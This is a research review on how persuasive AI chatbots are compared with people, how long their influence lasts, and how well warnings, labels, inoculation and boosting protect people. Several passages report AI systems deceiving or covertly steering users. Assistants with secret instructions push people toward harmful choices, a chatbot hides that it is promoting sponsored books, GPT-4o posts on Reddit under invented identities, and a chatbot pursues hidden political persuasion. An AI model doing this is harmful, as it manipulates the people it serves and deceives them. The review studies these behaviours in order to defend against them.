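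In another version, the AI had to keep its answers short. It used half as many words and made 18 claims instead of 26, but was not visibly less persuasive. People's confidence still fell by 13.8 points, so an AI can have a large effect with fewer claims. The result doesn't rule out an effect of claim density, because the comparison could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, going from 26 claims to 18 would reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points.

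In a second experiment, a single message about the participant's own theory replaced the conversation and kept an estimated 79% of the effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do about as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. The AI tied with the coached debaters when it was slowed, which supports this suggestion.

Even if the number of claims does matter, it may do so for several reasons, with different implications for people's judgement. Each claim may give listeners a little more reason to agree, in which case they are responding to evidence, as they should if it is true. Or they may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one, which would let a sender persuade them by padding the list. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants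 mostly failed to notice which were false.

Another possible explanation is that people differ in which argument would move them, and a persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely to hit on the right one than a persuader who makes 12. The persuader could then succeed by making many claims instead of predicting which one would work. A sender with forty facts about a railway wouldn't need to work out beforehand that a pensioner who sleeps badly will respond to night-time noise and local taxes, because it could give her nearly all forty. This would help explain why personal information added so little in the British study. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

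Confident wording is a possible alternative to claim density as an explanation for AI's advantage. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally", than human persuaders did, and that this statistically accounted for part of its lead. DeepSeek used such words even more but persuaded less well overall. In the contest with experts, AI used them less than people did and still won, so confident wording is unlikely to be the main explanation there.

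Newer models may make more claims without being asked to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion instructions from the 2025 British study and counted 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times as many as in the British study. The newer model is the obvious explanation, but the two studies were not a controlled comparison. If making more claims does make a message more persuasive, chatbots could become more persuasive as a side effect of becoming more informative.

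### Donations and petitions

People give up nothing when they report an opinion by moving a slider on a screen, so a change of opinion in an experiment may not lead to any action. The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether people would donate money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

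Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The AI increased the share of people who gave something by six percentage points more than the canvassers did, but most of its lead came from larger gifts. Donors who talked to the AI gave about 13 pence more than donors who talked to a canvasser. The money was a small windfall from the study, so the result may not apply to monthly donations from people's own bank accounts.

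*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that extra facts also explain the donation result, even though the AI in that study was told to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. In two experiments, AI asked people to sign real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

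The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the other strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points. How much people felt they had learned was closely related to changes in opinion but not to signing.

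The correlations are less informative than they look, because with only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a strong positive or negative relationship. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship hard to detect. The information strategy's last place is more informative, though that strategy still had a large effect.

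Hackenburg and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that changing people's minds is a different task from getting them to act. In their data, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A supporter of nuclear disarmament needs no more facts about warheads, but she may need someone to ask her to sign and help her do it immediately.

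Information therefore explains only part of AI's persuasiveness. It could explain the contests over opinions, where both humans and AI were more persuasive when they made more claims. It does not explain why people who already agreed signed petitions, and it may not explain the donations. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on every quality the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal and help with planning what to do. These ratings can't show which quality mattered, because people who have just given money may rate whoever asked them highly on everything.

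The two sets of results also limit what anyone can infer from opinion studies. A company that tests ten chatbots and picks the one that changes people's opinions most may not have picked the one that sells most, and a regulator who measures only opinions could miss a system that is good at getting supporters to turn out.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion disappears within months. In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from their first three experiments about the same issues again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3).

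The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by 1.5 points instead of 5.6. Opinions formed under a rapid stream of claims showed no sign of fading faster than those formed in slower conversations with people. The researchers also offered participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it participants gave.

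Because the effect fades, timing matters for a campaign. A conversation in the week before an election could have several times as much effect on the vote as the same conversation in spring. Fading matters less for a petition or a donation, which needs only a moment of agreement. The effect of talking to the same persuasive chatbot every week is unknown. Repetition might sustain or strengthen the effect, but it might also teach people to discount what they hear, as the shrinking lead in the quiz hints.

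### Where AI is superhuman

AI can justifiably be called superhuman at one fairly specific kind of persuasion, which is changing a stranger's opinion on a policy in a typed conversation when the stranger has agreed to take part and is paid. Leading models have done this better than championship debaters and professional canvassers who had time to prepare and could win money. In the same setting, they have also beaten canvassers at raising small donations. They were not compared with experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might do better.

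The AI's advantage may be limited to text. In the 95 seconds that a debater took to type 54 words, someone speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute could say nearly 240, which is close to the AI's 294. A speaking AI would also have to slow down for listeners to follow it. It would still have more facts at hand than most people, but speech would remove much of the speed difference that its lead seems to depend on.

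Researchers have started to study spoken persuasion by AI, though without comparing it to persuasion by people. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a model about the merits of feminism. Opinions shifted towards feminism even when the model had no instructions to take a side. The experiment shows that a spoken conversation with AI can influence people, but not whether a person would have been more persuasive.

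Trust could also change the result. Both kinds of persuader in these contests were strangers to the participants, but much real persuasion comes from friends, relatives and doctors. A trusted friend may not need to produce 37 facts about a policy to change someone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's lead may not hold against people the listener already knows.

Participants had also agreed to a conversation and had a reason to finish it. Someone who closes the chat after one message sees few of the AI's claims, so the AI's speed helps it very little. The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, but every subgroup consisted of people who sign up for online studies.

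## How people's own defences hold up and whether they can be strengthened

The people who talked to AI persuaders in these experiments could notice that somebody wanted to change their mind, doubt the source, check a claim, argue back, and trust the persuader less after catching it in a mistake. Their opinions still shifted on average, but the average doesn't show which of these ordinary defences failed. Other studies test the defences one at a time, and since late 2025 researchers have run several trials of ways to strengthen them against live AI persuaders.

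### Noticing the attempt

People use what they know about persuasion to tell a sales pitch from ordinary help, which is difficult when the two look alike. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five models in simulated advice conversations that opened with questions from Reddit forums on subjects such as politics, marketing and mental health. Without being told to persuade, the models used at least one of 40 persuasive techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 turns. Of the most popular human replies to the same posts, 63.4% contained at least one.

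The audit is less alarming than it looks. The most common technique, used in 68.9% of the models' turns, was an appeal to logic, and almost any helpful answer longer than a sentence or two would count as one. Offering reasons is also what separates persuasion from manipulation. The audit had no real users, so it can't show whether the techniques changed anyone's mind. But it does suggest that spotting a technique is a poor way to tell whether a chatbot has a hidden aim, because chatbots without one use these techniques all the time.

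Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested assistants with a hidden aim. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant, and rated them again. One assistant tried to help, and two had secret instructions to steer people towards a harmful option.

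In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases after talking to a manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% after talking to the neutral one. In the financial decisions, they switched in about 60% of cases after talking to the manipulative assistants. For the neutral one, the paper gives both 28.3% and 35.8%, one in its results and the other in its abstract.

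Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial decisions, 86.8% said the simpler one was helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive. More may have had suspicions, because the researchers never asked about motives directly. The second manipulative assistant could use a list of established psychological tactics. It steered people no better than the first, but 28.9% of those who discussed money with it mentioned a possible ulterior motive. This suggests that people notice some tactics, and that a persuader may do as well without those tactics.

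*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger study that used a real choice. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Of those who used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote them.

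Only 22.3% of the people who talked to this chatbot reported any bias. Of the titles those people said it had favoured, 80.1% were sponsored. People's main difficulty was realising that there was any bias to look for. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share who reported bias fell to 14.6%. This also cut the chatbot's influence by about half, though 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, twice the 20% expected by chance.

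The readers had little reason to be on guard. The sponsored books were no worse than the others, and people who had talked to the promoting chatbot were about as willing as anyone else to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. A reader nudged from one decent novel to another loses very little, as in Mercier's example of near-identical sodas. The results can't show how many people would notice the same steering when choosing a mortgage.

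### Warnings

If people mostly fail because they don't know there is anything to notice, telling them should help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this on 3,208 Americans who talked to an AI that usually argued against their view on housing or another political issue. Some first read four sentences explaining that language models can have motives besides accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side.

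This short warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). That was about two points on a 100-point scale, because views on many of the issues did not move very far even without a warning. In one of the two experiments, also telling some people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

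Some of the warning's effect may come from people not admitting that they changed their minds, because they could feel foolish saying so right after reading that an AI might manipulate them. The housing experiment partly guarded against this by having participants choose between two charities with opposing aims, though that was only one of five measures. The warning also came right before the conversation, whereas people who see the same notice every day on a chatbot's home page may stop reading it.

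Warnings helped the book buyers much less. One group learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some titles, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, against 61.2% without the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Random choice would have given 20%, so the warning and labels removed about a seventh of the steering. In another experiment, described by The Transmitter, people wrote essays on contentious issues with an autocomplete tool that made slanted suggestions. Their attitudes shifted toward the suggestions, and warning them beforehand made no difference.

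The results may differ because people in the political trials already held a view, and a warning gave them grounds to keep it. Someone with no particular novel in mind has no existing choice to keep, and may reasonably decide that a sponsored recommendation is still useful. A warning may also help more when it is specific and arrives during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that an interface that pointed out an AI's manipulative tactics as they appeared cut the average shift in belief from 15.3 points to 3.3.

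### Knowing that the source is an AI

Labelling a message as written by AI has not made it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The effects of AI-labelled and unlabelled messages differed by 0.11 points, and any real difference was probably smaller than two points.

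Most people noticed the label and believed it. Of those who were shown it, 94.6% thought an AI was the author, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. The label gave many readers new information, but it did not change how much the message persuaded them, and it made no significant difference to how accurate they thought the message was.

The wording may have made the AI more persuasive, because calling a model an expert recommends it as well as disclosing that it is an AI. The policies were also obscure, so few people had firm views on them, and chatbots were less familiar in mid-2024, when the study took place. Older participants responded somewhat less to a message when it was labelled as an AI's than when it was labelled as a human's. But studies of conversations are consistent with the main result. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello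 and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot could weaken belief in conspiracy theories even when people took it for a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots weaken such beliefs even though people perceive them as AI.

Labels probably do less than warnings because they are less useful for judging the source. Knowing that an AI wrote a message gives readers little information about whether the source is competent or means well, since the same model might write for a hospital or a fraudster. The warning Orchinik and Rand used was about motives.

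### Checking the claims

People who trust a source too much can still protect themselves if they notice that its claims are false. In the contests between AI and expert human persuaders, participants mostly didn't notice. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had lied or made things up, and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, which means that the share of inaccurate claims accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in people's suspicions. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

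Errors in the fact-checking would weaken any correlation, but they are unlikely to hide a strong one, since some models were far less accurate than others. A better explanation is that people had no prior knowledge to check these claims against. If a chatbot says a policy cut waiting times by 14% in Denmark, when the true figure is 4%, few listeners will already believe something that contradicts it. The AI also made a new claim about every 23 seconds, so looking up even a quarter of its claims would have taken longer than the conversation.

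People do better when they know something about the subject. In Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, where Claude and human persuaders argued for right and wrong answers, people who answered alone got 70.2% of the two-option questions right. People scored 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. They rejected most of Claude's bad arguments, but still scored 15 points lower than people who answered alone. The rules forbade web searches, so these scores measure what people can do from memory.

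A fluent explanation can make checking harder. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people predictions by GPT-4o, then asked them to judge, for example, whether a student had passed a course. The predictions were right about 70% of the time. People followed them more often when they came with a written explanation, whether or not they were correct, so the explanations did not improve the decisions. More persuasive explanations also seemed to make people worse at telling good predictions from bad ones, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

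Practice at spotting errors is of limited help when the error is a wrong number in a plausible sentence. Giving people something to check claims against is more promising, and an obvious option is software that checks them during a conversation.

### Arguing back

Knowledge also supplies counterarguments. In the expert contests, the AI led human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among people who knew more. The difference is statistically significant but small, so being well informed removed less than a quarter of the AI's advantage. These figures only compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far well-informed people moved in total. The AI's lead may have been smaller among well-informed people because they argue back better, or simply because they had already heard more of the facts.

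Arguing against an AI is hard work. The AI made nearly six claims in an average message, so a person who rebutted one still had about five left to answer. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages may have left people less room to evaluate the claims and argue against them. But they note that opinions people form without much thought usually fade sooner, and the AI's effects did not.

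People can be provoked into arguing harder. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of it. Some had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of Sam Altman with one of that party's leading politicians.

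The strongest warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive (plausible range 16% to 40%). The share of people who gave up the belief entirely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with it. People who were warned wrote more and argued more, although the researchers had thought they might lose interest or brush the arguments aside. A milder message, which said that AI models have biases that their makers try to correct, had less effect than the partisan ones.

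The warning helped people resist persuasion, but it was closer to a failure at helping them judge the arguments, because ChatGPT had been told to be truthful and was defending the view that most academic economists hold. It led people to reject good arguments by telling them that the other political side was behind those arguments. It also slightly reduced their trust in AI to give reliable information. The warning's effect did not detectably vary with how much people said they knew about the topic, so the extra arguing it prompted seems to have come more from party loyalty than from expertise.

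### Learning from experience

Individuals may also learn to discount chatbots by using them. The quiz offers some evidence, because each participant dealt with the same persuader throughout and heard arguments for the wrong answer about half the time. Liu and colleagues compared how often people followed the persuader before and after they had clearly rejected one of these wrong arguments, defined as staying at least 80% confident in the right answer. These people followed Claude 72.6% of the time before and 60.5% after, and DeepSeek 67.0% before and 57.4% after. The rate for human persuaders hardly changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%.

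The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it is more convincing because the drop did not appear with human persuaders. It should have appeared with them too if it only reflected the kind of person who sees through bad arguments. People may have learned faster about the models partly because the models sounded alike from one question to the next. Another model counted an average of 5.3 repeated rhetorical patterns in Claude's conversations and 3.1 in the humans'.

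People learn unusually well from quizzes, though, because they sometimes know the answer for certain and can see that the persuader is wrong. A voter who hears misleading statistics about immigration may never find out that they are misleading. When nothing reveals the deception, experience may even make people less wary. In the emotional decisions that Sabour and colleagues studied, people were somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful option in later scenarios than in earlier ones, although this trend was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

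### Inoculation and boosting

Researchers have tried to prepare people to resist misleading messages. The best-known method is inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading technique and showing them a weakened example before they meet the real thing. The psychologist William McGuire developed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. He tested it on beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Because people had never had to defend these beliefs, a single critical essay could badly weaken them. Reading a weak attack and its rebuttal protected people against a stronger attack later, and worked better than reading more arguments in favour of the belief.

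Inoculation combines a warning with a rebuttal. The warning makes people realise that their belief is vulnerable, which gives them a reason to prepare, and the rebuttal gives them counterarguments to use. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a 2010 review by Banas and Rains found that inoculation can also work against arguments that the treatment never mentioned. Smith and colleagues cite the same review for effects of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is respectable for a treatment that takes a few minutes.

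Because nobody can write a rebuttal in advance for every false story, newer versions, often called prebunking, teach people to recognise techniques that many false stories share. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* describes the largest field experiment, which put 90-second videos in YouTube's advertising slots and reached about 5.4 million users. The videos showed harmless examples of emotional language, false choices between two options, and scapegoating. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who had seen a video were about 5% better at recognising the technique when a one-question survey appeared within a day. The gain per person was small, but it was cheap to achieve.

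Inoculation wears off, but most studies have not measured how quickly. Of the 42 studies covered by the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 35 measured the effect immediately. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments that followed a total of 11,759 participants over time and found that reminders of the lesson prolonged the protection.

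The bigger problem with using these methods against AI is that they prepare people for the wrong techniques. The YouTube videos covered tricks used in angry posts and propaganda. The AI that won the opinion contests was calm and packed with facts, so someone trained to look for scapegoating would have found very little to object to. A suitable inoculation might show people a polite chatbot making a dozen claims for one side of an argument, then reveal which three were false and which important facts it left out.

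Boosting, a broader approach named by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, teaches people skills they can use in many decisions, without pushing them towards any particular choice. One such skill is lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar website to search for what others say about it, as professional fact-checkers do. Another is recognising tailored messages. In experiments by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021), filling in a short personality questionnaire made people up to 26 percentage points better at recognising which advertisements were aimed at their own personality. A written description of the personality trait did not help, so people apparently had to think about themselves.

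Researchers have tested at least one boost against live AI persuaders. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game called LLMimic, in which players act as a language model in training. They guess the next word in a sentence, copy example answers, and choose the reply that a reward system would prefer. They also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals. Afterwards, each of the 274 participants talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

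Players had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot than people who had watched a video on the history of AI. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%, so the trial justifies pursuing the idea but gives little indication of how well it works. Players also rated their understanding of AI more highly, but that rise did not explain why they were harder to persuade. The success rate fell for the honest charity as well as for the chatbot used simply to get money.

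### Better judgement or less trust

That last result raises an objection to much of this research. An intervention can make people believe fewer false statements by making them believe fewer statements of any kind. Suppose people believe 60% of the true items in a test and 40% of the false ones before a training session, and 50% and 30% afterwards. A study that included only false items would report a success. But out of 100 true items and 100 false ones, people would make 80 mistakes both before the training (40 true items rejected and 40 false ones believed) and after it (50 and 30).

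Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how well people pick out faint sounds and images, separates the two effects. Its measure of discernment, called d-prime, compares how readily people accept true and false items:

d′ = z(share of true items believed) − z(share of false items believed)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 40% becomes −0.25 and 30% becomes −0.52. Before the training, d-prime is 0.25 − (−0.25), which comes to 0.51 when calculated from unrounded values. Afterwards it is 0 − (−0.52), or 0.52. People have become more suspicious but hardly any better at telling true from false. If belief in the true items had stayed at 60%, d-prime would have risen to 0.78.

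| | True items believed | False items believed | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 0.51 |
| After, with less trust in everything | 50% | 30% | 0.52 |
| After, with better discernment | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |

Whether general suspicion helps depends on how much of what people hear is false. In the large British study, a fact-checker rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. Out of 100 such claims, people like those in the first row would misjudge 40. People like those in the second row would misjudge about 46, because their suspicion would lead them to reject more true claims than false ones. If only 19% of the claims were accurate, the same suspicion would reduce the mistakes from 40 to about 34.

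In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed data from earlier experiments on inoculation games and found that the games had mostly made players more likely to call any news item false. In the meta-analysis of 42 studies, 31 reported how credible people found false information, but only 12 reported how well they distinguished it from true information.

Researchers who work on inoculation have replied with new data. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues found in 2024 that the games improved discernment when players also practised on examples and were told whether their answers were right. Almog Simchon, van der Linden and colleagues later pooled about 30 experiments using signal detection methods, and reported that inoculation improved discernment without making people more inclined to reject everything. Two studies that didn't use games give this reply some support.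 *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that prompting people to think about accuracy made them slightly better at judging false statements that argued against climate action, and barely changed how they judged true ones. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) found that inoculation on climate change and genetically modified food made people's news choices more reliable, because they became less likely to click on unreliable headlines.

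The reply is reasonable for inoculation against misleading news, where the gains are real but small. It doesn't settle the question for AI, because the trials against live persuaders have mainly measured how much less people's views shifted. DiGiuseppe and Robison showed that a warning can block accurate corrections. Orchinik and Rand chose issues with decent arguments on both sides, so neither side was the right one to move towards, and they say the effect on beneficial persuasion still needs testing. A trial could test this by having the same AI argue for true conclusions with some people and false ones with others, with and without the warning.

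The quiz varied whether the persuader was right, but offered no warning or training. Over the ten questions, people's willingness to follow Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for the wrong answer, and hardly changed when it argued for the right one.

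## Effects outside experiments in advertising, news and politics

Participants in a persuasion experiment have agreed to listen before the conversation starts. A campaign or a company has to reach people first. It then has to get them to reply, change their minds, and hope the change lasts until they vote or buy something. The number of people it influences is a product:

people influenced = people reached × share who engage × share persuaded by an exchange × share who stay persuaded

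Doubling a campaign's reach, its engagement, the share of people it persuades or the share who stay persuaded doubles the result. A better chatbot makes no difference if nobody responds to the campaign. Laboratory studies measure the share persuaded and sometimes the share who stay persuaded, but they provide little evidence about reach or engagement because researchers pay people to take part.

### From a text message to a vote

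The following example combines figures from unrelated studies, so it only illustrates the calculation and does not estimate the effect of any real campaign.

Before the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a chatbot to text voters the group had identified as undecided and offer to answer questions about her record. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%.

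Trials published in *Nature* in 2025 measured how conversations with chatbots affected voters. The chatbots argued for a leading candidate before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the American trial took place two months before the vote and involved more than 2,300 people. Likely Trump voters who talked for about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Futurism's *Based Voters* reports that the Harris chatbot got one participant in 21 to change their choice, and the Trump chatbot one in 35.

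In the large British study of political persuasion, roughly 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

| Step | Figure used | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Received a text | | 1,100,000 |
| Replied | 0.9% | 10,000 |
| Changed their vote after the conversation | 1 in 21 | 476 |
| Still persuaded a month later | 40% | 190 |

On these figures, the campaign would gain about one vote for every 5,800 people it texted. Texting in the last few days of the campaign would avoid most of the fading and bring the total closer to 476. If 10% of people replied instead of 0.9%, about 2,100 would still be persuaded after a month.

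The example could overstate or understate the effect. Someone who replies to a text may send one message and stop, while participants in the trials talked for several minutes. But voters know less about a state judge than about a presidential candidate, so a conversation might move them more. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the *Nature* trials, reports effects of 10 points or more on the 100-point scale for a Massachusetts ballot measure. The chatbots were also better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at mobilising supporters, so they are less useful to a campaign that mainly needs its own supporters to vote.

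### Texts and phone calls from campaigns

In most campaigns that use AI texting, a person writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when someone answers. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes several companies selling the service. Convos, which helped build the Wisconsin chatbot, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many.

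Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. One of its partners said that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both figures could be right if campaigns text the same people several times, but the lower one is closer to the 1.7% of targeted voters who responded in a midterm campaign that Tadepalli cites. Only 10% to 20% of those who respond to Vector Political exchange ten or more texts, which is between five and 20 of every thousand people even at its higher response rate.

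Campaigns have reasons besides persuasion to use these chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia. Parsi called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters because he wanted people to feel the campaign was listening. The chatbots also record what voters care about, and campaigns can use that information in later messages even if the conversation didn't change anyone's mind.

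Unwanted texts can also put people off. One Ohio voter told NPR that she got up to five political messages a day and didn't know who was behind them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research measures how attitudes change when people have to see the message, not whether they consider such outreach legitimate. Someone who resents the text may think less of the candidate without replying, and a study of the people who reply would miss that.

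Tadepalli finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, and an error that large would easily hide a few thousand votes. Most of the money also went on advertisements that AI had helped to make. Viewers could not talk to these advertisements, and conversation seems to give AI its advantage over people.

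Ethan Busby and colleagues tested AI phone calls, which allow a real conversation, in a study published in *PNAS*. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls*, reports that the team recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025. An AI caller talked to each person about government spending on either national defence or aid to the poor. The caller was about as persuasive with a male voice as with a female one. People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men.

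The research team's earlier summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, also reported no overall difference between the voices, but it found a penalty for female-sounding voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. A campaign would therefore gain little overall from choosing one voice over the other. The participants had signed up for the study, so the trial doesn't show how many voters would stay on the line when a machine called them unexpectedly.

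### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users without telling them about the experiment. They had GPT-4o post from anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts changed people's minds often enough to rank in the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In OpenAI's internal test, the same model had scored at about the 78th percentile, but contractors rated written arguments and nobody measured whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

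The accounts also used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Nobody had asked the people arguing with them whether they would take part in research. Anyone who responded to the supposed rape victim with sympathy, or with their own experience, did so because of a deception they would probably not have agreed to. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

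Linch calls the experiment unethical but considers it more realistic than most laboratory studies, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. The point about deception is fair, but the forum was unusually favourable to a persuader, since its members post there to hear opposing arguments. An invented life story also gives an argument authority that its reasons may not deserve, so the ranking can't show how much of the success came from good arguments and how much from the lies.

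### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, which a campaign or an anonymous account has to compete for. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether such a company could change users' political views by giving its chatbot a hidden instruction. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

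For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to mention UBI only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot over the same period. At the end, some of them had one conversation with an AI that argued openly against their view, like the conversations in most persuasion experiments.

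The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (plausible range 0 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation would shift it by 21. The one-point estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

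Limited reach explains only part of the small effect, however. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Adjusting for this, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who had such a conversation because of the instruction. That is roughly twice the effect across all participants, but only about a fifth of the 0.36 found in the open conversation. The estimate is imprecise, but even the top of its plausible range, zero to 0.136, is well below 0.36.

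A passing mention is probably a weak form of persuasion. The sentences about universal basic income (UBI) totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for persuasion later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions shifted no more.

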